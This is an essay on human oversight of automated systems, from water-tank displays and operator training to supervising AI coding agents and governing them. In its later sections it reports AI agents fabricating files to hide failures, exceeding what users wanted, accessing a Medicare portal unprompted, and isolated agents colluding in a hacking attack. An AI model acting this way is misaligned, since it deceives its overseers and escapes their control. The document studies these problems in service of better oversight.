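Many control rooms use mimic displays, which are diagrams of pipes, pumps and valves with a reading beside each one. The operator has to combine the readings mentally. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed, starts from the physical laws that constrain the process. The display shows the relationships between readings, so an operator can see when a relationship no longer holds.

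The level in the water tank obeys conservation of mass: A × dh/dt = q_in − q_out, where A is the tank's floor area, h is the level, and q_in and q_out are the flows in and out. In the earlier example of a leak, the controller kept the level at 3 meters by opening the inlet valve further each day. Suppose a 20 percent opening admits 40 cubic meters an hour, the amount customers use. On the second day, the valve is 40 percent open and admits 80 cubic meters an hour, while the outlet meter still reads 40. If the floor area is 100 square meters, the level should be rising by 40 centimeters an hour. Because the level is steady, 40 cubic meters an hour must be escaping without passing through the outlet meter.

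A mimic display could show all these numbers. An ecological display might also draw the two flows as bars and join them with a line whose slope shows how fast the level should be changing. On the second day, the line would slope upward while the trend for the actual level stayed flat, and the supervisor could see the mismatch without arithmetic.

This approach should be especially useful for faults that nobody anticipated, because mass is conserved whatever has broken. In *Providing Operator Support During Monitoring for Unanticipated Events Through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues compared ecological and mimic displays in a full-scope nuclear simulator with licensed operators. The ecological displays had a marked advantage when operators were monitoring for unanticipated events, but not on other types of task. The experiment had only six crews, so it could have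 missed smaller benefits on those other tasks. In results from the same research program, ecological displays also had an advantage for situational awareness, but only in scenarios where operators could not rely on procedures.

Designers have to analyze each process separately, and the plant may need more sensors. Without a meter on the tank's outlet, there would be no outflow reading to compare with the inflow. The display also shows that something is wrong, but not always what. If customers were using 80 cubic meters an hour but a faulty outlet meter read 40, the supervisor would see the same display as with the leak.

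### Displays that show what the automation is doing

An ecological display of the tank would not explain why the controller had moved the valve. Transparency, meaning a display of what the automation is doing, why, and what it expects to happen, is intended to fill this gap. (In remote-controlled robotics, "transparent" can mean the opposite, that the operator hardly notices the machine.)

In 2014 Jessie Chen and her co-workers at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of transparency with three levels, which parallel Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection:

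| Level | What the display shows | At the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and actions | The controller is closing the valve from 30 to 20 percent to hold 3.0 m |
| 2 | Reasons | Outflow has dropped by a third since midnight |
| 3 | Expected results and their uncertainty | The level will peak at 3.2 m, give or take 0.1 m, at about 3 a.m. |

The Lion Air aircraft would have covered the first two levels if it had displayed a message that MCAS was lowering the nose because one sensor had measured too steep an angle. A later paper on the model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, argues that when machines work as teammates, transparency must go both ways, so the machine would also need information about the person.

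The broadest summary of the evidence is by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They screened 1,575 papers and found 17 studies that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. Nine of these measured SA, some with SAGAT and some with self-ratings such as SART. The results depended on what participants had to do:

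| Participants' task | Studies | Performance with more transparency | Workload | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the automation's proposals | 6 | Three found more accurate judgments and one found no effect. Effects on speed varied | No change | Only one study measured it, and SAGAT improved but SART did not |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Usually better | Usually lower | Improved or unchanged |
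| Watch only | 6 | Rarely measured | Mixed | Mixed |

Only two of the 17 studies found that giving operators more information increased their workload. The evidence on situational awareness is less convincing, because there are few studies and several used self-ratings, which are a poor guide to what people know.

Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other non-experts. Four used experts, but in two of those the experts were car drivers, which leaves one study of airline pilots and one of nuclear operators. The pilots evaluated an automatic planner's proposals for diverting aircraft to other landing sites, and checked them less when the planner was more transparent. The explanations may have shown the pilots that a plan was sound, or a plausible explanation may have made them stop checking. The more accurate judgments in other studies support the first interpretation, but those participants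 were not pilots.

Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with nuclear operators. In the first two, they showed the automation's activity beside the relevant component on the operators' usual displays and added spoken and visual messages. Operators responded faster to plant upsets, detected more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. They rated their own SA higher only in the second experiment, where the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

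In the third experiment, automation ran the whole plant through a cold start, and separate displays showed the automation's past and current actions. SA and workload did not change, but operators detected fewer deviations and did fewer checks. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The automation was also far more extensive than in the first two experiments, so the location of the information may not explain the difference in results. If it does, that would be a good reason to put such information on the main displays.

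More recently, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 ships' navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected SA and task performance but not workload. The experiment helps ease the shortage of professional participants, although interpreting a display is easier than taking over a ship.

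### Changing who does the work

Adaptive automation might take over tasks when the operator is busy and hand them back when things are quiet, so that the operator stays involved without being overwhelmed. In adaptable automation, the operator decides when to hand over or take back tasks, and in mixed-initiative designs, either the operator or the machine can propose a change. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that recommends such designs for supervising several machines at once.

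The experiments only modestly support this idea. The ten-minute changeovers that Parasuraman and colleagues tested did not measurably harm performance, but the results do not show that alternating prepares operators for a sudden failure. Kaber and Endsley's 2004 results suggest that handing back the wrong part of the task may do little for situational awareness.

A system that adapts to the operator's workload also has to detect overload correctly. Suppose a supervisor is overloaded 2 percent of the time, and a detector using heart rate and eye movements catches 90 percent of those moments but also reacts to 10 percent of ordinary ones. It would signal overload 11.6 percent of the time, correctly for 1.8 percent and falsely for 9.8 percent. About five out of six signals would therefore be false, and each could take work away from a supervisor who was coping well. The supervisor would also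 have to keep track of who was controlling the valve, which could create new mode confusion.

A fixed schedule of manual control avoids the detection problem. The supervisor might operate the valve by hand for half an hour on each quiet night, with the automatic controller ready to take over if the level drifts too far. Control would be less precise during that half hour.

Intermediate automation keeps the operator involved in part of the task at all times, but Kaber and Endsley found no level of automation that was best on every measure. The transparency experiments suggest that a machine that proposes an action should also give its reasons. These experiments compared proposals with different amounts of explanation. They did not compare proposals with full automation, so they do not show that proposing an action is safer than taking it automatically.

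The type of task may matter more than any of these choices. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* examined seven factors that might affect SA and found that the type of task had the strongest association with it. Designers should therefore be cautious about applying results from one kind of work to another.

### Practicing by hand and in simulators

Suppose the tank's controller fails once every two years and five supervisors share the shifts equally. Each supervisor can expect to deal with one failure in ten years. Two simulator sessions a year, with three failures in each, would let each supervisor practice on 60 failures in that time.

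Running the real plant by hand helps the supervisor learn how quickly the water responds to the valve. But the plant is usually working normally during this practice, so the supervisor learns little about jammed valves or false readings, and any mistake affects customers. Mistakes in a simulator don't affect customers, but the simulator contains only the faults its designers thought of, and an exercise may leave out complications such as the many messages the Air France copilots faced.

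Evidence about how quickly operators lose their skills is weaker than the case for practice might suggest, because accident reports and one-off tests rarely distinguish skills operators have lost from skills they never had.

The treatment works could find out how often supervisors need to practice by testing them at different intervals after training. Suppose supervisors have 15 minutes to stop an overflow. If they can stop a simulated one in 10 minutes when tested a month after training, but need 20 minutes when tested after a year, then annual training is not enough. The tests should include failures that the supervisors do not expect, since someone who knows that the gauge is about to fail will probably notice it sooner than on an ordinary shift.

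Experience also seems to help. In research on remote ship monitoring cited by Saghafian and colleagues, experienced operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at handling several alarms at once. We can't infer from this how much training would help a newcomer, because the experienced operators may differ in other ways.

Some grid operators already worry about losing their manual skills. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports a survey of operators in the Nordic countries, which received 15 responses. The operators considered automation essential for a power system that wind and solar generation have made more volatile, but they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need.

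Svensson (2025), in *Being in Control*, reports more detailed answers from what appears to be the same questionnaire. Twelve of the 15 respondents expected more automated tools to make their work more efficient, and nine were optimistic about such tools. Nine were dissatisfied with the tools they had. Several complained that new tools arrived with bugs or without proper training, and one asked, "Will we keep the manual fallback procedures fresh?" Another doubted that operators wanted to spend time learning to fix bugs and understand algorithms.

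Practice alone may not preserve a manual fallback in the Nordic electricity market, which is moving from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods. One operator told Svensson that people could not repeat their current manual work every 15 minutes. If that is right, even well-practised operators would need a simpler procedure or more staff when the automation failed.

These answers are opinions from very few people. Nine of the 15 were optimistic, but even if the sample were random, the share of optimists among all Nordic grid operators could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 80 percent. The sample was not random, because contacts at the grid companies passed on the questionnaire and some contacts never replied.

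### Should people make the fast decisions?

Some decisions, like those in the last seconds before the Spanish blackout, have to be made too quickly for any display or training to help. Even a longer warning may not be enough. Saghafian and colleagues cite a review that found drivers of automated cars often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task, roughly ten times the average takeover time. A car moving at 30 meters a second travels 810 meters in 27 seconds.

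The alternative is automatic protection, which acts without waiting for a person. If controller failures threaten to overflow the tank four times a year and the supervisor prevents nine out of ten overflows, the works can expect 0.4 overflows a year. A float switch that closes a second inlet valve, and fails once in 100 times, would reduce this to 0.04 even if the supervisor did nothing. If the supervisor could still catch nine out of ten of the remaining failures, the figure would fall to 0.004. The switch needs its own sensor and valve, because if it shared the controller's gauge, both would fail when that gauge stuck.

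Operators can also override automatic protection that is working. At Three Mile Island, the emergency water injection would have saved the core if the operators had not reduced it. This is a strong argument against letting operators override automatic protection when their information is poor.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, object to treating human variability mainly as a source of error. They argue that work as people do it always differs from work as designers imagine it, because nobody can foresee every condition. People adjust what they do to make up for the difference. Hollnagel and Dekker see variability as an asset because removing it would also remove the adjustments that keep imperfect systems working.

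Hollnagel and Dekker argue that a computer program has a limited set of states and can respond properly only to inputs that its designers defined. The designers therefore also have to assume that the user will interpret each output in one of the expected ways. But a person who always did so would be of little help in a situation the designers had not considered. Hollnagel and Dekker say there is ample evidence that departing from procedures can be safer than following them, particularly in unusual situations.

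One example is a study of anesthesia teams that had received a new system for monitoring heart patients. Its standard display did not suit the work, so before each operation technicians connected, labeled and calibrated sensors in a long sequence to produce a usable screen, which the teams came to call the "normal" screen. Without this workaround, they would have struggled to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, although a better design would have made it unnecessary.

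The 737 MAX is another example of what people can contribute. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the crew stopped MCAS without knowing that it existed. A rule against interfering with automation would not have helped them.

Examples of successful improvisation do not show how often improvisation goes wrong. Hollnagel and Dekker themselves want to keep variability "within acceptable limits", so they have to decide what those limits are for a particular system.

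A simple calculation helps with one such limit, whether operators should be able to override an automatic protection. Let q be the chance that the automatic action is wrong, s the share of wrong actions that the operator corrects, and w the share of right actions that the operator mistakenly stops. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the override is worth having when

q × s > (1 − q) × w

If the protection acts wrongly 1 time in 100 and operators would correct 60 percent of those errors, the override helps only when they stop fewer than about 1 in 165 correct actions. If the protection acts wrongly 1 time in 10, that limit rises to about 1 in 15 at the same correction rate.

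Operators who can see why the protection acted should make fewer mistakes of both kinds, so better displays strengthen the case for an override. When the first seconds matter most, the protection can act immediately and leave people to decide what to do next. For instance, the float switch closes the inlet, and the supervisor then works out how to keep the town supplied.

### Which remedy for which failure?

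Saghafian and colleagues reviewed 12 articles on automated systems and found that researchers used "oversight" in much the same way as "transparency". They argue that oversight requires more, because a person who understands a system also needs the authority and ability to intervene and reverse faulty decisions. A choice of remedy therefore has to start with what the operator lacked:

| What was missing | Example | Remedies that could help | What would not be enough |
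|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | At Three Mile Island, no instrument showed how much water covered the core | More sensors, fewer unimportant alarms, ecological displays and transparency | More authority to act |
| Agency | In Ohio, operators could disconnect few customers from the control room | Remote switches, clear authority, practice, and automatic protection that gives people more time | A clearer display of the overload |
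| Control | On the Ethiopian flight, the crew could not move the stabilizer by hand | Limits on what the automation can do, independent barriers, and backup controls that work in an emergency | A message identifying MCAS |

Adaptive automation and intermediate levels of automation may preserve both awareness and the ability to act by keeping the operator involved, but they cannot replace a missing sensor or repair a leaking valve.

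A drill at the treatment works could show which remedy it needs. If the supervisor does not notice a simulated overflow, the works should examine the display first. If the supervisor notices but cannot get through the locked gate to the hand valve, the works needs another key or a remote switch. If the supervisor closes the valve and water still flows in, the works needs a new valve. The works should repeat the drill after each repair, because nobody will discover the locked gate until someone notices the rising water in time to go to the valve.

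## What changes when the automated system is an AI?

A drill at the treatment works shows operators what to expect next month only if the controller still behaves the same way. That is a safe assumption for a controller that follows a fixed formula, but less safe for one built with machine learning, which learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote.

Many of the newest automated systems are AI agents, which use software tools to run code, change files or send messages. Most depend on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text. An agent's operator is often just its user, who sets the task, approves some of the steps and has to notice any mistakes.

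### Endsley's five ironies of AI

In 2023, Mica Endsley extended Bainbridge's argument to AI. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* describes five ironies, some of which have aged better than others:

| Irony | Endsley's reason | Does it still hold in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is still not that intelligent | It reworded existing text, had no model of cause and effect, and coped badly with new situations | Partly out of date |
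| The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the less people understand it | Learned behavior has no readable rules and can change | Yes |
| The more capable the AI, the worse people compensate for its faults | People know less about the situation and don't notice that they know less | Partly, since experienced users do step in more often |
| The more intelligent the AI, the harder it is to see its limits and biases | Even its developers may not know what the training data left out | Probably |
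| The more natural its language, the harder it is to judge its reliability | Confident prose hides sources and uncertainty | Yes |

Endsley's first irony is now the most outdated. She wrote that ChatGPT was ["only capable of rephrasing the information in its underlying database"]. In early 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* cited an estimate that the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. A program that only rephrased text could not do that. But a system that fails at half of such tasks still needs someone to catch the failures, so her practical conclusion that designers must plan for people to work with AI has held up better.

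The other four ironies apply even to capable AI. If Endsley is right, they become more serious as AI improves, because a system that copes with more situations gives its operator fewer reasons to check it. This is her automation conundrum again, and it has the same limitation that few experiments have studied highly reliable automation.

Some of her examples for the fifth irony are also dated, such as an early 2023 test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 misinformation topics. Her explanation, which does not rely on that figure, is that people judge information partly by its source, its age and whether other data contradict it, and a smoothly written paragraph can leave out all three.

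### Which problems are new?

According to Endsley, AI causes the same problems as older automation: loss of skill, added complexity, sudden peaks in mental workload and reduced situational awareness. An operator who has stopped checking the tank will be slow to take over whether a formula or a neural network was moving the valve.

A newer difficulty is that a controller can learn its behavior without producing rules that engineers can read. An engineer can use the formula u = K(r − y) to work out what the tank's controller will do at any water level, but may have to test a learned controller case by case. If the controller uses ten readings and each can take ten values, there are 10 billion combinations, and a computer testing 1,000 a second would need about 116 days to try them all. Engineers can test a sample instead, but the sample may leave out the combination that occurs during a burst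 pipe.

An update can make those tests outdated. Boeing also changed how MCAS behaved, but it could describe the change in a sentence, and pilots could learn it. Changes to AI products are often harder to describe and arrive quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares its coding agent, Claude Code, with OpenAI's Codex, using versions available on July 17. By the time Anthropic published the comparison on August 7, OpenAI had released a new version of the feature tested, which Anthropic noted could change the results.

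An agent's account of its own work may also be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which models' written reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions, and other research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. A report such as "I ran the tests and they passed" has the same weakness as the valve light at Three Mile Island if the agent can produce it without running the tests. An operator needs a separate record of what the agent did.

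Explanations help only up to a point. Endsley cites work by Druce and colleagues, who found that people form highly inaccurate mental models of AI systems and resist correcting them. She adds that nobody has time to study a complex explanation during a fast-moving event. For such events, she recommends a live display showing the task, the AI's state and abilities, and how the work is currently divided between person and machine.

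### Does overseeing an agent wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and her co-authors make a stronger claim than Endsley: "Oversight degrades the overseer." Two of them work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the third is at the research institute Data & Society. They wrote a position paper, which builds its argument on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that somebody has to judge an agent's actions while it is running, because agents can take costly or irreversible actions, developers cannot test every possible sequence of actions beforehand, and a person who sees only the finished output will miss some errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act and many company guidelines call for human oversight, but Mitchell and colleagues say that both give little attention to whether a person can realistically provide it.

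The agent keeps asking for permission, and the user gradually stops reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. The user also does less of the underlying work, and so loses or never acquires the skill needed to judge it. Developers may also treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, in which case careless approvals would reward plans that are easy to approve.

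The evidence for approval fatigue includes Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. This does not show that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of requests if only 1 in 1,000 were dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on personal accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post, which show that some people find the work tedious but not how many.

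A study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) comes closer to the behavior in question. In it, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Passi also co-wrote the position paper, so the two sources are not fully independent.

Most evidence of skill loss comes from work other than overseeing agents. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined deskilling among endoscopists who had used AI in colonoscopies. Their study was observational, so other changes over the same period could have affected the doctors' performance. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but did not test whether those people would catch an agent's mistake. Overseeing agents could plausibly cause a similar loss, given what happens with other automation,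 but this is an inference.

The training loop is the most speculative part, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" themselves. Suppose 10 percent of an agent's plans contain a serious fault. Reviewers spot 60 percent of the faults in detailed plans but only 10 percent of those in short, confident summaries, and they approve everything else:

| | Detailed plans | Confident summaries |
|---|---|---|
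| Plans approved | 94% | 99% |
| Faulty plans approved, as a share of all plans | 4% | 9% |

A developer who trained the agent to win approval would favor the summaries, even though more than twice as many faulty plans would get through. Researchers have measured parts of this process. Cheng and colleagues (2026), for instance, found that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. But none of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues assemble has followed the whole loop, from a tired reviewer to a worse agent.

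### How much can one person review?

Even a reviewer who doesn't tire may have too much to read. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to judge each one, reviewing an hour of the agent's work takes about 5.6 hours. To keep up, a single reviewer would have only 3.6 seconds per action.

Checking a random tenth of the actions would take 33 minutes, but nine out of ten harmful actions would never reach the reviewer. Having software select the suspicious ones is better. Suppose 2 of the 1,000 actions are harmful, and the software flags 80 percent of harmful actions and 1 percent of harmless ones. It would flag about 12 actions an hour. The reviewer could check these in four minutes at the same pace, or spend five minutes on each. But about 10 of the 12 would be false alarms, so the reviewer might learn to dismiss flags. The software would also miss a harmful action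 every two and a half hours on average, and the reviewer would have no reason to look for it.

A person could also review larger pieces of work. If the agent grouped its 1,000 actions into 20 batches and each batch took three minutes to check, one reviewer could just keep pace. But a reviewer who sees a batch after the agent has finished it can correct only reversible mistakes. This may be acceptable for edits to a draft, but not for a command that opens a valve.

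### How often do users approve, interrupt or delegate?

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. When the agent presented a whole plan, they rejected it 39 percent of the time. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to single commands, though a user may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

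Anthropic also reports a more direct test of attention. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work in a prepared coding environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Auto mode, an automatic check that uses an AI classifier to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

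The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the main reason they did poorly, because they approved about five out of six dangerous commands even when fresh. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared much about a test environment that contained none of their own work. Professionals protecting their own systems could do better.

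The testers also tended to miss the same commands as auto mode. They caught just 6 of the 116 commands it missed. If people and software had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Adding this kind of human approval to the automatic check would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Many users have stopped approving individual actions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. In its February study, Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 percent.

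The same study also suggests that users do not simply disengage as they gain experience. New users interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), while experienced users interrupted in about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The reasons for interrupting give this interpretation some support. In 32 percent of cases, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, though in another 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An AI model classified these reasons, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying conversations because of privacy limits.

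Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer modes in which users no longer have to approve routine actions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from August 14, 2026, and announced in October that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of a restricted workspace. Codex sessions in this mode stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions under manual approval.

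These figures come from companies that sell the agents and want them to run longer. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he asks for more independent confirmation, especially of the claim that auto mode resists hidden instructions in material the agent reads.

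Anthropic's classifier did worse in the company's own earlier test, missing 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic advised against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with auto mode.

Automatic approval also recreates a familiar problem with automation, in which a person has to take over without having followed the work. In Claude Code, if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session and the agent cannot make progress, the product returns to manual approval. The user, who may have spent the last hour doing something else, then has to work out what the agent was trying to do before judging its next request.

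### Objections and replies

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections to their argument, including that the mental effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's data partly support both sides. The rise in interruptions suggests that people learn over months when to step in, but the testers' results suggest that they still become less careful within a single session.

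Better tools and explanations may solve only part of the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that these will help solve it, but say that explanations require the same critical attention that heavy use of AI may weaken. Better tools also cannot fix a schedule that keeps one person approving requests all day. The higher rejection rate for plans supports the case for better tools, because it suggests that changing what people review can change how closely they look.

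Mitchell and colleagues argue against the expectation that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI do what people want. They say that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences could make matters worse if the people giving the ratings are inattentive. This is a good reason to keep some form of oversight, but a weaker reason to keep asking users to approve each command, because software caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's experiment and did not get worse as the session went on. People could instead set the limits on what an agent may do, review its plans and audit its records.

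### Proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for the developers of agents and the organizations that use them. Developers could ask users to record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, require explicit confirmation before serious actions, and group related actions for review. Organizations could schedule breaks, have people do some of the work without AI, stop rewarding reviewers for speed, and make sure that reviewers do not benefit from approving the result.

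One proposal is to measure oversight directly by planting known errors, called canaries, in the agent's output. Suppose a reviewer sees ten canaries over a month. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors would find nine on average, while one who performs like the paid testers would average one or two and have a 23 percent chance of finding none. Ten canaries would therefore be enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one, but not to detect a small decline.

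Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results. They also cite evidence that people may dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI. Earlier research supports some of the measures, but the paper does not test them together. A company that adopted all of them might lose much of the time its agents saved.

### Two incidents in which awareness came late

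Reviewing an agent's requests is useful only if the agent makes a request, or if somebody is watching when it acts. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI learned what its own agents had done only afterwards:

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions | June 18 | July 11 to 13 |
| OpenAI learned of its agents' role | August | July 20 |
| Disclosure | OpenAI told the US government on September 10 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 |

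In the first incident, OpenAI agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people. OpenAI did not learn of this for at least 44 days. It then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay but not the second, because by then OpenAI knew about the access.

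The Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had made the attack public four days earlier, so it knew about the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved.

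METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior and published its findings on August 26. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. At 20 seconds each, reading 70,000 items would take one person nearly ten working weeks. OpenAI needed an alarm to alert someone to the activity because, as in FirstEnergy's control room in 2003, having the data in the system was not enough.

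### AI in industrial control

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security agency and other partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise plant owners to understand the risks of AI, consider whether it suits the task, govern and test it, and build in human oversight and safe ways to fail.

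At the treatment works, an AI might forecast the town's overnight demand and suggest a target level for the tank, while the ordinary controller still moves the valve. If the controller rejects any target outside 2 to 4 meters, and a separate float switch still closes the inlet when the water gets too high, a bad forecast may waste pumping but should not flood the site. The supervisor would still need to practice forecasting by hand, because the controller would accept a target of 2.2 meters, which could leave the town short of water the next morning.

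The guidance offers advice but does not measure how well operators oversee AI in working plants. Amazu and colleagues' simulated-plant experiment included an AI decision-support system, but the study was too small and relied too much on students to show this.

Most of the data on how people supervise agents come from programming, which accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's February study. No other field made up more than a few percent. Only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared to be irreversible, which helps explain why many users are comfortable letting an agent work and correcting it later. A plant operator can't undo a tank overflow the way a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file.

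## Why does governance fail when operators cannot see or act?

Operators cannot undo some kinds of damage, such as a flood, so the people who govern an automated plant need to catch problems before they do much harm. Many safety rules, including the EU's rules for AI, give this job to a person who watches the system and can step in. If that person cannot see the system's state or change it, a company can formally comply with the rule and still have no working safeguard.

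### The argument in steps

Suppose the water company's license requires the tank to stay between 2 and 4 meters. To govern the tank, somebody has to detect when the level leaves that range, bring it back, establish who was responsible, and change something so that it is less likely to happen again. A lack of visibility, agency or control affects these steps differently:

| Step | Without visibility | Without agency | Without control |
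|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the departure | The gauge sticks at 3 m and nobody notices the overflow | Not affected | Not affected |
| Correct it | Nobody knows to act | The hand valve is behind a locked gate | The supervisor shuts the valve, but water leaks past it |
| Assign responsibility | Nobody can show who could have known | The supervisor may get the blame for doing nothing | The supervisor may get the blame for doing the wrong thing |
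| Learn | Investigators have to guess the cause | The works may retrain the supervisor and leave the gate locked | The works may rewrite the procedure and keep the worn valve |

Detecting a departure requires only visibility, but to correct it the supervisor must also be able to reach a valve that works. Suppose the supervisor notices 90 percent of departures in time, can reach a valve in 90 percent of those cases, and the valve works in 90 percent of the cases where he or she reaches it. The supervisor then corrects 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, of departures. If the supervisor notices only 20 percent, he or she can correct at most 20 percent, even if the valve is always within reach and always works.

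Responsibility and learning depend on what people can reconstruct later, so good records can partly make up for poor visibility at the time. On the evening of the 2003 blackout, the regional coordinator MISO found the loss of the first Ohio line in its own logs. This was too late to help Cleveland but useful to the investigators.

The argument applies only where safety depends on a person. The float switch that closes the tank's inlet works whether or not anyone is watching. Someone still has to notice if the switch breaks, but may have weeks to do so.

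### Oversight and control are different jobs

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that laws and standards confuse control with oversight. In the paper, control is what people do before or during operation to prevent failures, such as programming a limit or approving an action. Oversight either happens afterwards, as when an auditor reads the logs, or consists of policy and management. The discussion of the tank uses "control" more narrowly, to mean whether an intervention works.

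Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control. For example, a person alerted by anomaly-detection software still needs a way to stop the system. Similarly, experts who attack an AI system before release to find weaknesses make it safer only if someone fixes what they find.

Control needs either clear limits set in advance or a person who can judge each case in time. Engineers can set complete limits for a fuel injection pump, which works too fast for a person to supervise. They cannot do this for a general AI system whose tasks and surroundings keep changing, so such a system depends more on human judgment during operation. Oversight needs people who understand the system well enough to recognize a failure, since an auditor who does not know what an error looks like will miss it in the log.

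Whether a person counts as part of a system, and so as control, or as someone who checks it from outside is partly a management decision. An inspector at the end of an automated production line could be either. Manheim and Homewood accept this ambiguity but want companies to state which arrangement they have and how it meets its purpose.

Regulators often use "oversight" and "control" differently. The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as active involvement in monitoring a system and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene, and concentrates on systems in live operation. Manheim and Homewood would call much of that control. A company with excellent audit logs and no way to stop its system could therefore claim oversight under their definition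 but not under the supervisor's. OpenAI discovered its agents' probable role in the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack ended, so it could still investigate the attack but could no longer prevent it.

### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for an accident can wrongly fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly protects the technological system by absorbing the blame. Elish's cases include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where much of the public discussion focused on the operators' mistakes.

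A more recent accident shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's original automatic emergency braking during self-driving and stopped putting a second employee in each car. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

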